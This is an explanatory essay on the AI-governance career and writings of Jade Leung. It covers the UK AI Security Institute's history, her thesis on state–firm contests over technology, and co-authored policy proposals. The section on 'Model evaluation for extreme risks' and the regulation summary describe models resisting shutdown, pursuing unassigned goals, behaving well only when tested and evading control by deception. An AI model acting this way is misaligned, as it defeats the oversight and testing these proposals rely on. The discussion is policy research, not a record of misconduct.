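# Jade Leung on governing frontier AI

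## Jade Leung's career and the institutions she worked in

Jade Leung is an engineer by training who works on the governance of artificial intelligence. Since the end of September 2026 she has been Vice-Chair of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced AI models, and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, the unit that carries out the Prime Minister's AI strategy. Before that she was the Institute's chief technology officer and, from August 2025, AI adviser to two prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Her views matter largely because she has dealt with the question of who should make decisions about powerful AI from inside a university, a leading AI company and a government, and because she helped to build the Institute.

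AI governance is how societies steer the development and use of AI, through laws, public bodies, agreements between states, and the rules that companies set for themselves. Leung's work mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which may have abilities dangerous to public safety. Which models count as frontier AI changes over time. The British government's 2023 definition, quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and the models that met it in 2023 are now far behind. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice break into a computer network. Evaluations matter to governance because a rule meant only for dangerous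 models is useless until someone can tell which models are dangerous.

### Auckland, Oxford and GovAI

Leung earned a first-class degree in civil engineering from the University of Auckland in 2015 and won a Rhodes Scholarship to study at Oxford in 2016. She also has a master's degree in environmental policy from Cambridge. In 2019 she finished a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. In her thesis, she examined the history of earlier strategic technologies for clues about who would govern AI.

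At Oxford she also helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute, a university research centre concerned with large-scale risks to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe directed the group. On its page *Jade Leung*, GovAI credits her with having "helped to co-found and lead" the group as Head of Research and Partnerships.

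The post brought her into the field while it was still very small. In *Jade Leung*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile from her GovAI years, she said she felt lucky to take part in "the earliest days of its growth". The drawback, she said, was that "you always feel like you're running out of time". GovAI still lists her as an affiliate. Her page there includes two widely read policy papers from 2023, one on regulating frontier AI and one on evaluating models for extreme risks. Both have many co-authors and date from after she left for industry.

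### OpenAI

Leung then joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as its governance lead, and stayed until October 2023. Her next employer, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), announced her recruitment in its second progress report and credited her with leading OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. She focused on the regulation of frontier AI, international governance, and "safety protocols for upcoming generations of AI systems". A safety protocol, in this sense, is a procedure that a developer commits to follow as its models grow more capable, such as which tests to run and what to do if a model fails one.

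According to the Taskforce's list of subjects, Leung's work at OpenAI covered the rules that governments might impose on companies like OpenAI and the rules the company would impose on itself. The Taskforce had reason to be generous in describing a new recruit, and it named no particular OpenAI policy as hers. After October 2023 she worked on the same problem for the government.

### How a taskforce became the Institute

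The government that hired her had very little expertise in frontier AI. In April 2023 it had announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding, Computer Weekly reported. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses.) When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, he found that the responsible department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience.

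In September the body took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to evaluate risky models, because otherwise "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". The Taskforce sat inside DSIT, under the same spending controls as the rest of the department, but Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. Several large AI companies had promised in June to give the government early access to their models, but the Taskforce lacked people who could make use of that access.

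Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total went from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by 30 October, when he announced that Leung had joined. The measure is crude, since experience doesn't guarantee good tests, but it shows how fast the team grew. Hogarth admitted that the government could not match the industry's pay. TIME's *Jade Leung* (2024), a profile by Billy Perrigo, reports that Leung took a large pay cut. She told Perrigo she did so because decisions about how to govern AI systems should rest with "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", and such a body has to stand outside the companies that build the models.

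Two days after Hogarth's announcement, the first global AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. In the last week of October, the government had published a set of papers on what frontier AI could do and what might go wrong. The dangers they covered ranged from fake images that erode trust in digital information to artificial general intelligence that threatens human existence. According to Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the government wanted the main discussion paper to help the summit base its discussions on evidence and to show that a state could assess these systems for itself. It made what Hogarth called the "unusual decision" to include previously classified information. Leung had only just arrived, so there is little reason to treat the papers as her work.

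The Taskforce's researchers opened the summit with demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. By Hogarth's count, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that AI poses significant risks. Nine leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release.

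The summit also launched the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body with a larger mission that took over the Taskforce's work. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had already announced it in a speech on 26 October, almost a week before the delegates met, although Hogarth's 2024 report presents it as an outcome of the summit. The summit added the companies' agreement to testing, without which the Institute would have had much less to do.

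That agreement was voluntary. Three years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the Institute highly effective in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but point out that it still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

### When she became chief technology officer

Leung entered government in October 2023 and became chief technology officer of the new Institute between February and May 2024, though some accounts combine the two events. According to Perrigo's profile, she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become chief technology officer, and Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, also treats the two events as one. The Institute's own reports point to the later date for her appointment. Hogarth gave her no title when he announced her arrival in October 2023, or in February 2024, when he called her a "safety protocols pioneer" in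 a report that gave the research directors' titles. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, lists her appointment as chief technology officer among the things done "since February" and adds that she had joined the previous October.

Leung's job involved both recruitment and science. According to Perrigo, she worked on making the Institute capable of first-rate safety research, and her main responsibility was to design and oversee evaluations of whether models could help people carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Institute had just over 30 technical researchers when it announced her appointment. The AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. It is hard to say how much of that growth is due to Leung, because Hogarth chaired the Institute throughout and, from early 2024, Leung shared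 its research leadership with three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal.

### Paris and the change of name

In February 2025 British AI policy shifted its emphasis from safety to security. At that year's international AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February, about 60 countries signed a closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the UK and the United States refused. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security.

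On 14 February Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

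The Institute's research changed less than its new name suggests. Weapons and cyberattacks were already at the top of Hogarth's list of testing priorities a year earlier. That list also included effects on individuals and society, the area one would expect the renaming to change, but the Institute still studies AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience as AI spreads. It also still studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and whether people can keep control of them. The clearest changes were the addition of crime and the explicit exclusion of bias. Ministers made both of that week's decisions, and Leung's post as chief technology officer doesn't show what she thought of either.

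### Adviser to the Prime Minister

On 15 August 2025 the government announced that Leung would also become the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she would answer directly to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and divide her time between 10 Downing Street and the Institute. She replaced Matt Clifford, an investor who had been vice-chair of the original Taskforce's advisory board and had helped prepare the Bletchley summit.

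The brief was much wider than testing. She was to help the country benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects, and the announcement tied the work to economic growth. The role gave the person who oversaw the government's evaluations direct access to the Prime Minister, which is presumably the kind of access an institute without legal powers most needs. It also made her partly responsible for promoting the technology whose dangers she was measuring. The announcement did not cover what should happen if the two duties conflicted.

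Her reporting lines changed within a year. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, and that Narayan, his AI minister, became the first to attend cabinet. Days later, in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced a new AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, and moved responsibility for the Institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Institute's website still lists it as part of DSIT.

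The public evidence of what Leung achieved as adviser comes mostly from one press release, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In it, Narayan thanked her for building the Institute, for "securing a landmark AI deal between the UK and Ukraine" and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", which are areas where the government speeds up planning permission and power connections for data centres. Ministers' farewell messages tend to be generous, and Narayan did not describe Leung's part in the deal or the zones. The government adopted the zones in January 2025, on Clifford's recommendation, seven months before Leung became adviser, so she can only have helped carry out an existing policy. In its own, more restrained summary, the Cabinet Office says she "helped shape" the government's approach to advanced AI and played "a leading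 role" in establishing the Institute. The second claim has much better support, since the progress reports of 2023 and 2024 recorded her part at the time.

### The changes of September 2026

The same release, dated 23 September 2026, announced that Leung would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month. She became Vice-Chair of the Institute, Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, and a part-time Distinguished Visiting Fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public-policy research centre at Stanford University. Vallance's AI Taskforce, created in July 2026 to spread AI through public services and the economy, is a different body from the Frontier AI Taskforce that Leung joined in 2023.

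Her new role is to give strategic advice, not to run the Institute. Its Director is Henry de Zoete, himself a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warns about the growing risks of AI and was made public on 30 November, as Burnham wanted. It came from the Institute's two directors, and Leung did not sign it. The Institute's statements since October are not a guide to her opinions.

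The adviser post appears to be empty. The Cabinet Office promised a successor "in due course". A month later EconoTimes, relaying a report in The Guardian, wrote in *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) that Burnham was still looking for someone to advise on frontier AI, its use in public services and its effect on jobs, especially those of new graduates. On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, but no new adviser. No appointment had been made public by early December.

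## How states, firms and researchers contend over a new technology

Leung wrote her Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), before she worked for a company or a government. It is about what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which are widely applicable and have great economic value and large effects on national security. Businesses want such a technology for profit, governments want it for growth and defence, and its development depends on continuing research, so states, firms and researchers always have a stake in it. Her central claim is that these groups contend over it in a similar way each time, and that earlier cases therefore give some basis for forecasting the politics of AI.

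### The model

Each group's goals stay the same throughout. The state, by which Leung means a national government, wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers, whom she defines as people at academic and non-profit institutions, want to pursue their research, preferably in the open.

Four things determine how far each group gets its way:

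- Research funding is a resource for the state and for firms. It constrains researchers, who depend on other people's money and the conditions attached to it.
- Innovation capacity is the ability to push the technology forward. All three groups can have it.
- Legislation is a resource only for the state. Firms and researchers have to obey it.
- Public concern constrains the state, which answers to voters, and firms, which can lose customers and staff. Researchers can draw on it when they speak for the common good.

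The technology then passes through three phases. In the first, emergence and promise, scientific breakthroughs open up a field, and the state pays for most of the work because private investors find it too uncertain. The second, commercialisation and proliferation, begins when the first companies and patents appear. Private investment rises sharply, the research community becomes international, and armed forces take an interest. In the last, consolidation and contestation, a few large firms dominate the market and their conflicts with the state intensify, typically after an accident or misuse frightens the public.

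Over these phases, funding and innovation capacity move towards firms. Legislation becomes a stronger tool for the state because there are now specific products and companies to regulate.

In Leung's account, two groups have a synergy when their goals align and one has what the other lacks, and a conflict when their goals diverge and at least one can obstruct the other. For example, a government may want a technology for its armed forces that it can't build, and the firm that makes the best version wants to sell it. Their synergy strengthens as the firm's lead grows. But the firm also wants to sell abroad, and the government, which fears that enemies will get the product, can ban its export. That conflict strengthens too. The government comes to depend on firms more and to restrain them more at the same time, which is probably the most useful idea in the thesis.

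### Cryptography through the three phases

Until the 1970s, the US government did almost all American research on cryptography, the science of codes, mainly at the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never been in contact exchange messages that an eavesdropper can't read. Two years later three researchers at MIT turned the idea into a working method, RSA, that companies could build into products.

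The NSA tried to stop public research on cryptography from spreading. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, the main funder of this research, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over it. The agency backed down when an official challenged the claim. The same year an NSA employee warned a professional association of engineers that papers at its coming conference would break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency tried to classify two outside researchers' inventions and gave up both attempts after public protest.

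The government had more success with a firm, IBM. It wanted an encryption standard for both its own offices and private companies, and it adopted an IBM algorithm. Before the adoption, IBM cut the key length by more than half at the NSA's insistence, which made the code easier to break.

In the second phase, roughly the 1980s, banks and computer networks created a large market for encryption. An academic panel rejected compulsory limits on publication and agreed only to a voluntary scheme in which researchers could show the NSA their papers in advance. Many did, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than a tenth of them. By then the agency had also noticed that companies could meet its needs more cheaply than it could, and it started a programme to develop products with them.

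The open fights over encryption came in the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. All but two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were negative. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices to get the market started, but other buyers took fewer than 8,000. Export controls lasted longer. American firms could sell strong encryption at home but only weak versions abroad, and foreign competitors supplied the rest of the world. The White House dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

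A second round of conflict followed in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had been secretly weakening commercial encryption. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Less visible companies, such as telecommunications providers, kept cooperating with the authorities.

This history fits the model's account of who opposes whom, but gives it less support on who wins. Leung counts legislation as a resource that grew for the state in this case, but she concludes that firms apparently won on export controls and on access to encrypted data. The government used the law more and more willingly, but mostly failed to get what it wanted. This matters because Leung goes on to predict that the state will become both more inclined and more able to control AI.

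### Where history departed from the model

Leung's other two cases are aerospace and biotechnology. The table shows how seven relationships should have changed as the technology matured, and how she judged they did change.

| Relationship | Model | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State relies on firms' technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| State tries to stop firms spreading technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
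| Public attacks firms for selling to the state | Stronger | Not relevant | Not relevant | Stronger |
| State supports research | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| State tries to stop researchers spreading knowledge | Stronger | Not relevant | Stronger | Stronger |
| Firms support research | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | Stronger | Not relevant | Stronger | Not relevant |

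The relationships based on money and on the state's need for technology hold in every case, while those based on ethics and public opinion each appear in only one.

Aerospace departs furthest from the expected pattern, and Leung's main explanation is that the American government is the industry's indispensable customer. Even SpaceX, which also promotes space tourism, competes for NASA contracts. Aerospace researchers mostly worked for the state or its contractors, so they had little independence to object. Biotechnology grew out of civilian research, and the government cared first about its economic value. An early treaty against biological weapons had reduced military interest for decades, and security became central only after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In cryptography, researchers sided with firms against the state, so the expected conflict between researchers and firms never developed.

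Leung drew three refinements from these departures. It matters whether a technology began in defence or in civilian life, whether the state is an essential customer, and whether a firm is visible enough for public criticism to hurt it.

These refinements are sensible, but they also show how much the case studies shaped the model. Leung writes that she built it from earlier scholarship and "general intuition", then made some revisions in light of the case studies. A model adjusted to three histories will tend to fit them. All three are American, because the United States led in these industries and has a long enough record to study, so they offer little evidence about how the contest would go in China or Britain.

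Leung also relied on judgement when she picked the three cases from a list of seven candidates. She gave microprocessors a low score for security relevance, which looks odd now that two presidents have restricted the export of AI chips. AI is a better test of her argument than the three cases, since she made her predictions before most of the relevant events.

### Export controls, predicted and advised against

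Leung placed AI in the second phase from 2013 onwards and classed it as a technology with civilian origins. Her predictions were deliberately conservative. She assumed that AI would go roughly the way of its predecessors, whereas many commentators in 2019 thought that AI firms had become too big to regulate.

Her first prediction was that the American government would use export controls to put more legal limits on AI firms, mainly for national security. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, both the Biden and Trump administrations have since restricted exports of AI chips to China, and in January 2025 the Biden administration proposed extending controls to model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model processes information. The prediction was right but not very daring, since the Commerce Department had announced in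 November 2018 that it was considering such controls.

Other legal limits came from US states, which Leung's model leaves out because its "state" is a national government. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports for large AI developers, as The Paypers describes in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Leung also expected export controls on AI to work poorly, especially on software. A month after she submitted the thesis, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) advised American policymakers in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that export controls were at best a niche tool, and gave three reasons.

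The first problem with restricting AI exports is that a country can keep a product off the world market only if it and its allies dominate the supply, and for most components of AI the United States did not. The second is that code is hard to stop at a border, because anyone can send an algorithm over the internet. Controlling people instead of code would also do damage, since more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States was foreign, with the largest group from China.

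Their third reason was the cost to American industry, for which the evidence is weaker. Leung and colleagues write that a 1999 law restricting satellite exports contributed to a fall in the American share of the satellite components market, from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999, but a law passed in 1999 can explain only the very end of that fall. Their other example, hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales of encryption products, is stronger.

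Instead of controls, they recommended better science education, faster visas for skilled workers, and an international vision for AI that might include cooperation with China on safety research and technical standards. The one exception was the equipment and expertise for making AI chips, where they thought controls could plausibly work because a few democracies still led.

Washington has since concentrated on chips, so the evidence bears more on the exception than on the rule. Several assessments are unfavourable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes enforcement as leaky and undermined by smuggling, and argues that AI has outgrown a policy centred on hardware. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the controls with those of the Cold War, finds them similarly porous. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* warns that when allies have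 looser rules, foreign suppliers can fill the gap and American firms would lose market share, much as Leung and her co-authors feared. In December 2026 even Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

An export control that some buyers evade hasn't necessarily failed, because it can still slow a rival down. Delay was also one of the stated aims of such controls during the Cold War.

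### Which firms work with the military

Leung also predicted that AI firms would split into those willing to serve national defence and those that refused on ethical grounds. She pointed to 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. But defence contractors such as BAE Systems and Booz Allen Hamilton took on AI work without similar protests, and Anduril, a newer company, joined Maven. Leung expected most of the willing firms to be ones the public rarely notices.

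The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports part of this. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

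The pressure to serve defence that Leung predicted is clear in this case. But her division of firms into willing and unwilling is too simple for Anthropic, which was prepared to supply the military on conditions. When Google left Maven, the Pentagon could find other contractors, whereas this time the government penalised the company that set terms. Leung's model explains why a firm might hesitate to sell to the state, but it explains little about what the state then does to the firm.

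The law may still limit that power. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different statute, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Whether researchers lose influence

Leung's boldest prediction is that AI researchers will lose influence. Maven made them look powerful in 2019, but she thought it might be an anomaly. Amazon kept selling facial recognition software to government customers after its employees objected, and Microsoft kept its contracts with the immigration authorities despite a similar protest.

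Leung's argument has a gap because of how she defines researchers. In her model, researchers work at universities and non-profits, and they lose influence as innovation moves to firms. But her prediction is largely about researchers whom firms employ. They work where innovation capacity is growing, and a company that depends on scarce experts has reason to listen to them. The history of university biologists and independent cryptographers is weak evidence about how much influence such employees will have. Leung does add that employees may lose bargaining power as more people train in AI. This is a better argument for her conclusion, but it rests on the labour market and hardly at all on her cases.

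In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This suggests that the research community is not fading into the background. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown, and Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. It is unclear how much the letter influenced them. The signatories' appeal to the government suggests that they doubted they could slow their employers down by themselves.

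Leung named AI researchers as a possible exception to her forecasts. She wrote that they might be unusually international and mission-oriented, and could grow into "a coordinated, politically influential actor". So far the letter is evidence that they can coordinate, but their influence on policy is still uncertain.

Leung also expected governments to restrict the exchange of AI research, by law or by softer means such as review before publication, and this forecast has held up better. In December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but said they had restricted access to their findings.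 In 1977 the NSA had put its demands to a public funder and a conference of engineers, but this time it went to companies, where Leung's model predicts the research would be by now.

### The case for letting companies lead

In 2018, while still working on the thesis, Leung gave a talk that seems to support the opposite view. She argued from three premises that private AI labs should take the lead. The transcript was published as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019).

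The first premise is that states are ill-equipped to lead while the rules for AI are still forming. Many of the problems cross borders, beyond any one state's authority. States write laws as if a technology were fixed, but it keeps changing. Governments also lack the expertise to judge where AI is heading, so they either restrict it early out of fear or do too little too late.

The second is that the labs don't have these weaknesses. They see developments first, employ the people who understand them, and already operate across many countries.

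The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that companies can have selfish reasons to govern well. Badly designed regulation is expensive for them, so they gain by acting before the state does. They lose customers and employees when they offend the public. They also need stable societies and working markets. As a precedent, Leung cited firms that make DNA to order, which voluntarily began screening customers for malicious purposes a couple of years before screening became American policy.

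Leung did not think companies were enough. They can't pass laws, their interests can diverge from the public's, and outsiders are often better at checking compliance. She wanted a system led by the private sector but "publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

The third premise is the weakest. Companies that behave well to forestall regulation must believe that the state can regulate them, and the first premise gives them reason to doubt it. Leung called public opinion the more salient incentive for AI, but in her thesis she found the evidence on public concern too inconsistent to warrant much confidence. In the questions after the talk, she conceded that some companies don't care about safety and ethics and "can get away with it". She also gave IBM as an example of a leader on encryption standards, but according to her thesis, IBM weakened its algorithm at the NSA's request.

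One online commenter objected that Leung had made a straw man of regulation. A regulator can set the outcome it wants and let companies show how they will achieve it, or make named executives legally responsible. These approaches answer the complaint that law is too rigid, though the regulator would still need enough expertise to judge what the companies show it.

Two or three years after the talk, another reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with it. A colleague of Leung's replied that companies and governments had come under more pressure to act, the European Commission had proposed comprehensive legislation, and people now understood better which policies were sensible. These changes counted against the first two premises. The colleague also preferred to consider each area separately, since companies might be best placed to develop technical standards but not to decide how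 to update competition law. On the third premise, the colleague accepted that companies have incentives to act well but doubted that these outweigh their other incentives, and added that Leung had probably never claimed they did.

The talk and the thesis can be reconciled because the talk is about who ought to lead at the start, when firms know most and the rules are unformed, and the thesis is about what tends to happen later, when the state tries to take control back. Leung gave avoiding "costly conflict between states and firms" as one reason for companies to move first, and the thesis ends with the question of whether well-timed action could prevent such conflicts. On this reading, companies have a limited period in which to set good precedents. The premise most open to change was that governments lack expertise, and five years after the talk Leung joined a government team whose purpose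 was to acquire it.

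## Rules proposed for the companies that build frontier AI

Between 2019 and 2023 Leung co-wrote four proposals for what AI companies should do or be required to do. The earliest is close to her 2018 case for company leadership, because firms would make a promise without any action by the state. The last, published while she worked at OpenAI, would have allowed a government to stop a company from releasing a model. The papers have between 6 and 59 authors, so they are better evidence of the ideas she helped develop than of her own opinions.

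### A promise to share extreme profits

One company's AI might some day become so productive that the company earns a noticeable share of the world's income. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise, well before this could happen, to donate part of any such profits for the benefit of humanity. The money could, for example, pay to retrain people who lost their jobs to automation. The six authors, all at GovAI, deferred the question of who would distribute it.

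The amount a company owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

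If world product is $100 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in profit, it owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1 percent of the next $900 billion ($9 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $1 trillion ($200 billion). The total is $209 billion, a little over a tenth of its profits. The company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it still has a reason to earn more.

The promise costs little if a firm makes it early, when a windfall is unlikely. For a firm with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $649 million in today's terms, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (Their stated inputs, including a 10 percent discount rate, give a figure closer to $1 billion.) Their legal argument also depends on this low expected cost, because American courts judge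 a corporate gift by how reasonable it looked when the managers committed to it, however large it later becomes.

The obvious objection is that a company would avoid paying, through creative accounting, a loophole or plain refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that careful drafting, including provisions for monitoring and enforcement, would prevent some of this, but they concede that the Clause probably can't stop deliberate defiance by itself. This concession is serious because the Clause only matters once a company is immensely rich, and by then the company might have more money than most of the governments whose courts would have to enforce the contract.

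*The Windfall Clause* also accepts that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. The paper's case for the Clause is that it requires persuading a few firms rather than a political majority, and that it could send money across borders, which national taxes seldom do.

### Making companies' claims checkable

Outsiders can look for a company's donations in its accounts, but its safety claims are much harder to check because they usually can't see how it built or tested its system. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made ten recommendations for giving outsiders better evidence. They include rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems and public money for computing power, so that academics can test companies' claims. Leung was one of the paper's 59 authors, most of whom did not necessarily endorse everything in it.

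A company that sells a medical AI system may say it tested the system thoroughly, but not want to publish its data or trade secrets. A third-party auditor could examine them in confidence, compare the company's work with its claims or an outside standard, and publish a conclusion.

Audits would be voluntary under the proposal, and a company would accept one because it wanted customers or regulators to believe it. In 2020 there were no established methods for auditing AI, and it wasn't clear who would pay for audits or what would keep the auditors honest. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommended only a task force to study the options. They saw private audits as a complement to government regulation.

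### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) addressed what auditors need to test for, focusing on harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Leung was one of its 21 authors and had co-organised a workshop on such tests that February.

The proposals distinguish two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by finding and exploiting weaknesses in software or by giving workable instructions for a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully. Testers might check whether it pursues goals nobody gave it, resists being shut down, or gives in to malicious users.

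The distinction matters because a model may be able to plan a cyberattack and still reliably refuse to do so. Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it misbehaves. To release such a model, a developer would need strong controls against misuse and strong evidence of alignment. Evidence of alignment is hard to get. For example, if a model says in a test that it doesn't object to being shut down, this reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

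Test results should affect decisions from the start. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs, then keep testing as the new model trains. A worrying result could lead it to delay the run, change its methods or settle for a weaker model. The results would also help it decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. It would widen access gradually and keep testing, because users discover things that developers miss. It could also have to test a model before using it internally. A dangerous model would need stronger security, including protection against theft, close monitoring and isolation from outside networks.

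Developers would still make most of these decisions, and they have a commercial interest in going ahead. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulators or outside auditors might eventually have to approve risky training runs, and they want governments to require external audits of highly capable models.

They acknowledge that testing has limits. Testers cannot check for dangers that nobody has imagined, and they may fail to draw out some of a model's abilities. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when it reasoned step by step. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Companies might also train their models to pass, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars for emissions tests.

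A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, but nearly all these limits make a test that finds nothing much weaker evidence of safety. A rule that allows release after a clean result has to rely on that weaker evidence.

### What "Frontier AI Regulation" would require

The most ambitious of the four proposals, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), came two months later. It called for governments to set safety standards for the most capable models and make developers follow them. The title page credits Leung, Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe with significant contributions, including writing, research and setting the paper's direction. It also states that being one of the 24 authors "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper". Leung therefore helped shape the proposal, but her authorship doesn't show that she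 held any particular view in it, including its view of licensing.

The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety. Such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. A specialised program that only designs toxic molecules would not count as frontier AI, because narrower laws suit it better.

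The definition covers models that *could* be dangerous because many of the rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. A regulator would need some other way to decide which models to cover. One option is to set a threshold for the computation used in training, such as 10²⁶ operations, which was perhaps more than anyone had used by 2023. A developer knows in advance how much computation it will use, and one that can afford that much can probably afford to comply. But algorithms improve, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time, but did not commit to any definition.

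They argue that rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing or power grids, would miss some of the worst risks, partly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computation, but some skills, such as unscrambling words, have seemed to appear suddenly, though researchers dispute this. A model can also gain abilities after release, when users connect it to new tools or train it further on their own data.

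A developer that knows what its model can do still has trouble making it safe to release. Users find prompts that get around the model's restrictions. Whether an ability is useful or harmful also often depends on circumstances the developer can't see, such as whether persuasive text is for a company newsletter or for propaganda.

Models also proliferate. Training an advanced one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a copy costs far less. In February of that year, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights online against Meta's terms. Someone could even steal a model before its release, which is one reason the proposed rules begin at the development stage.

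The regulation would have three building blocks. The first is a process in which companies, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives write and update safety standards. The second is registration and reporting, backed by audits and whistleblower protection, so that regulators know what companies are building.

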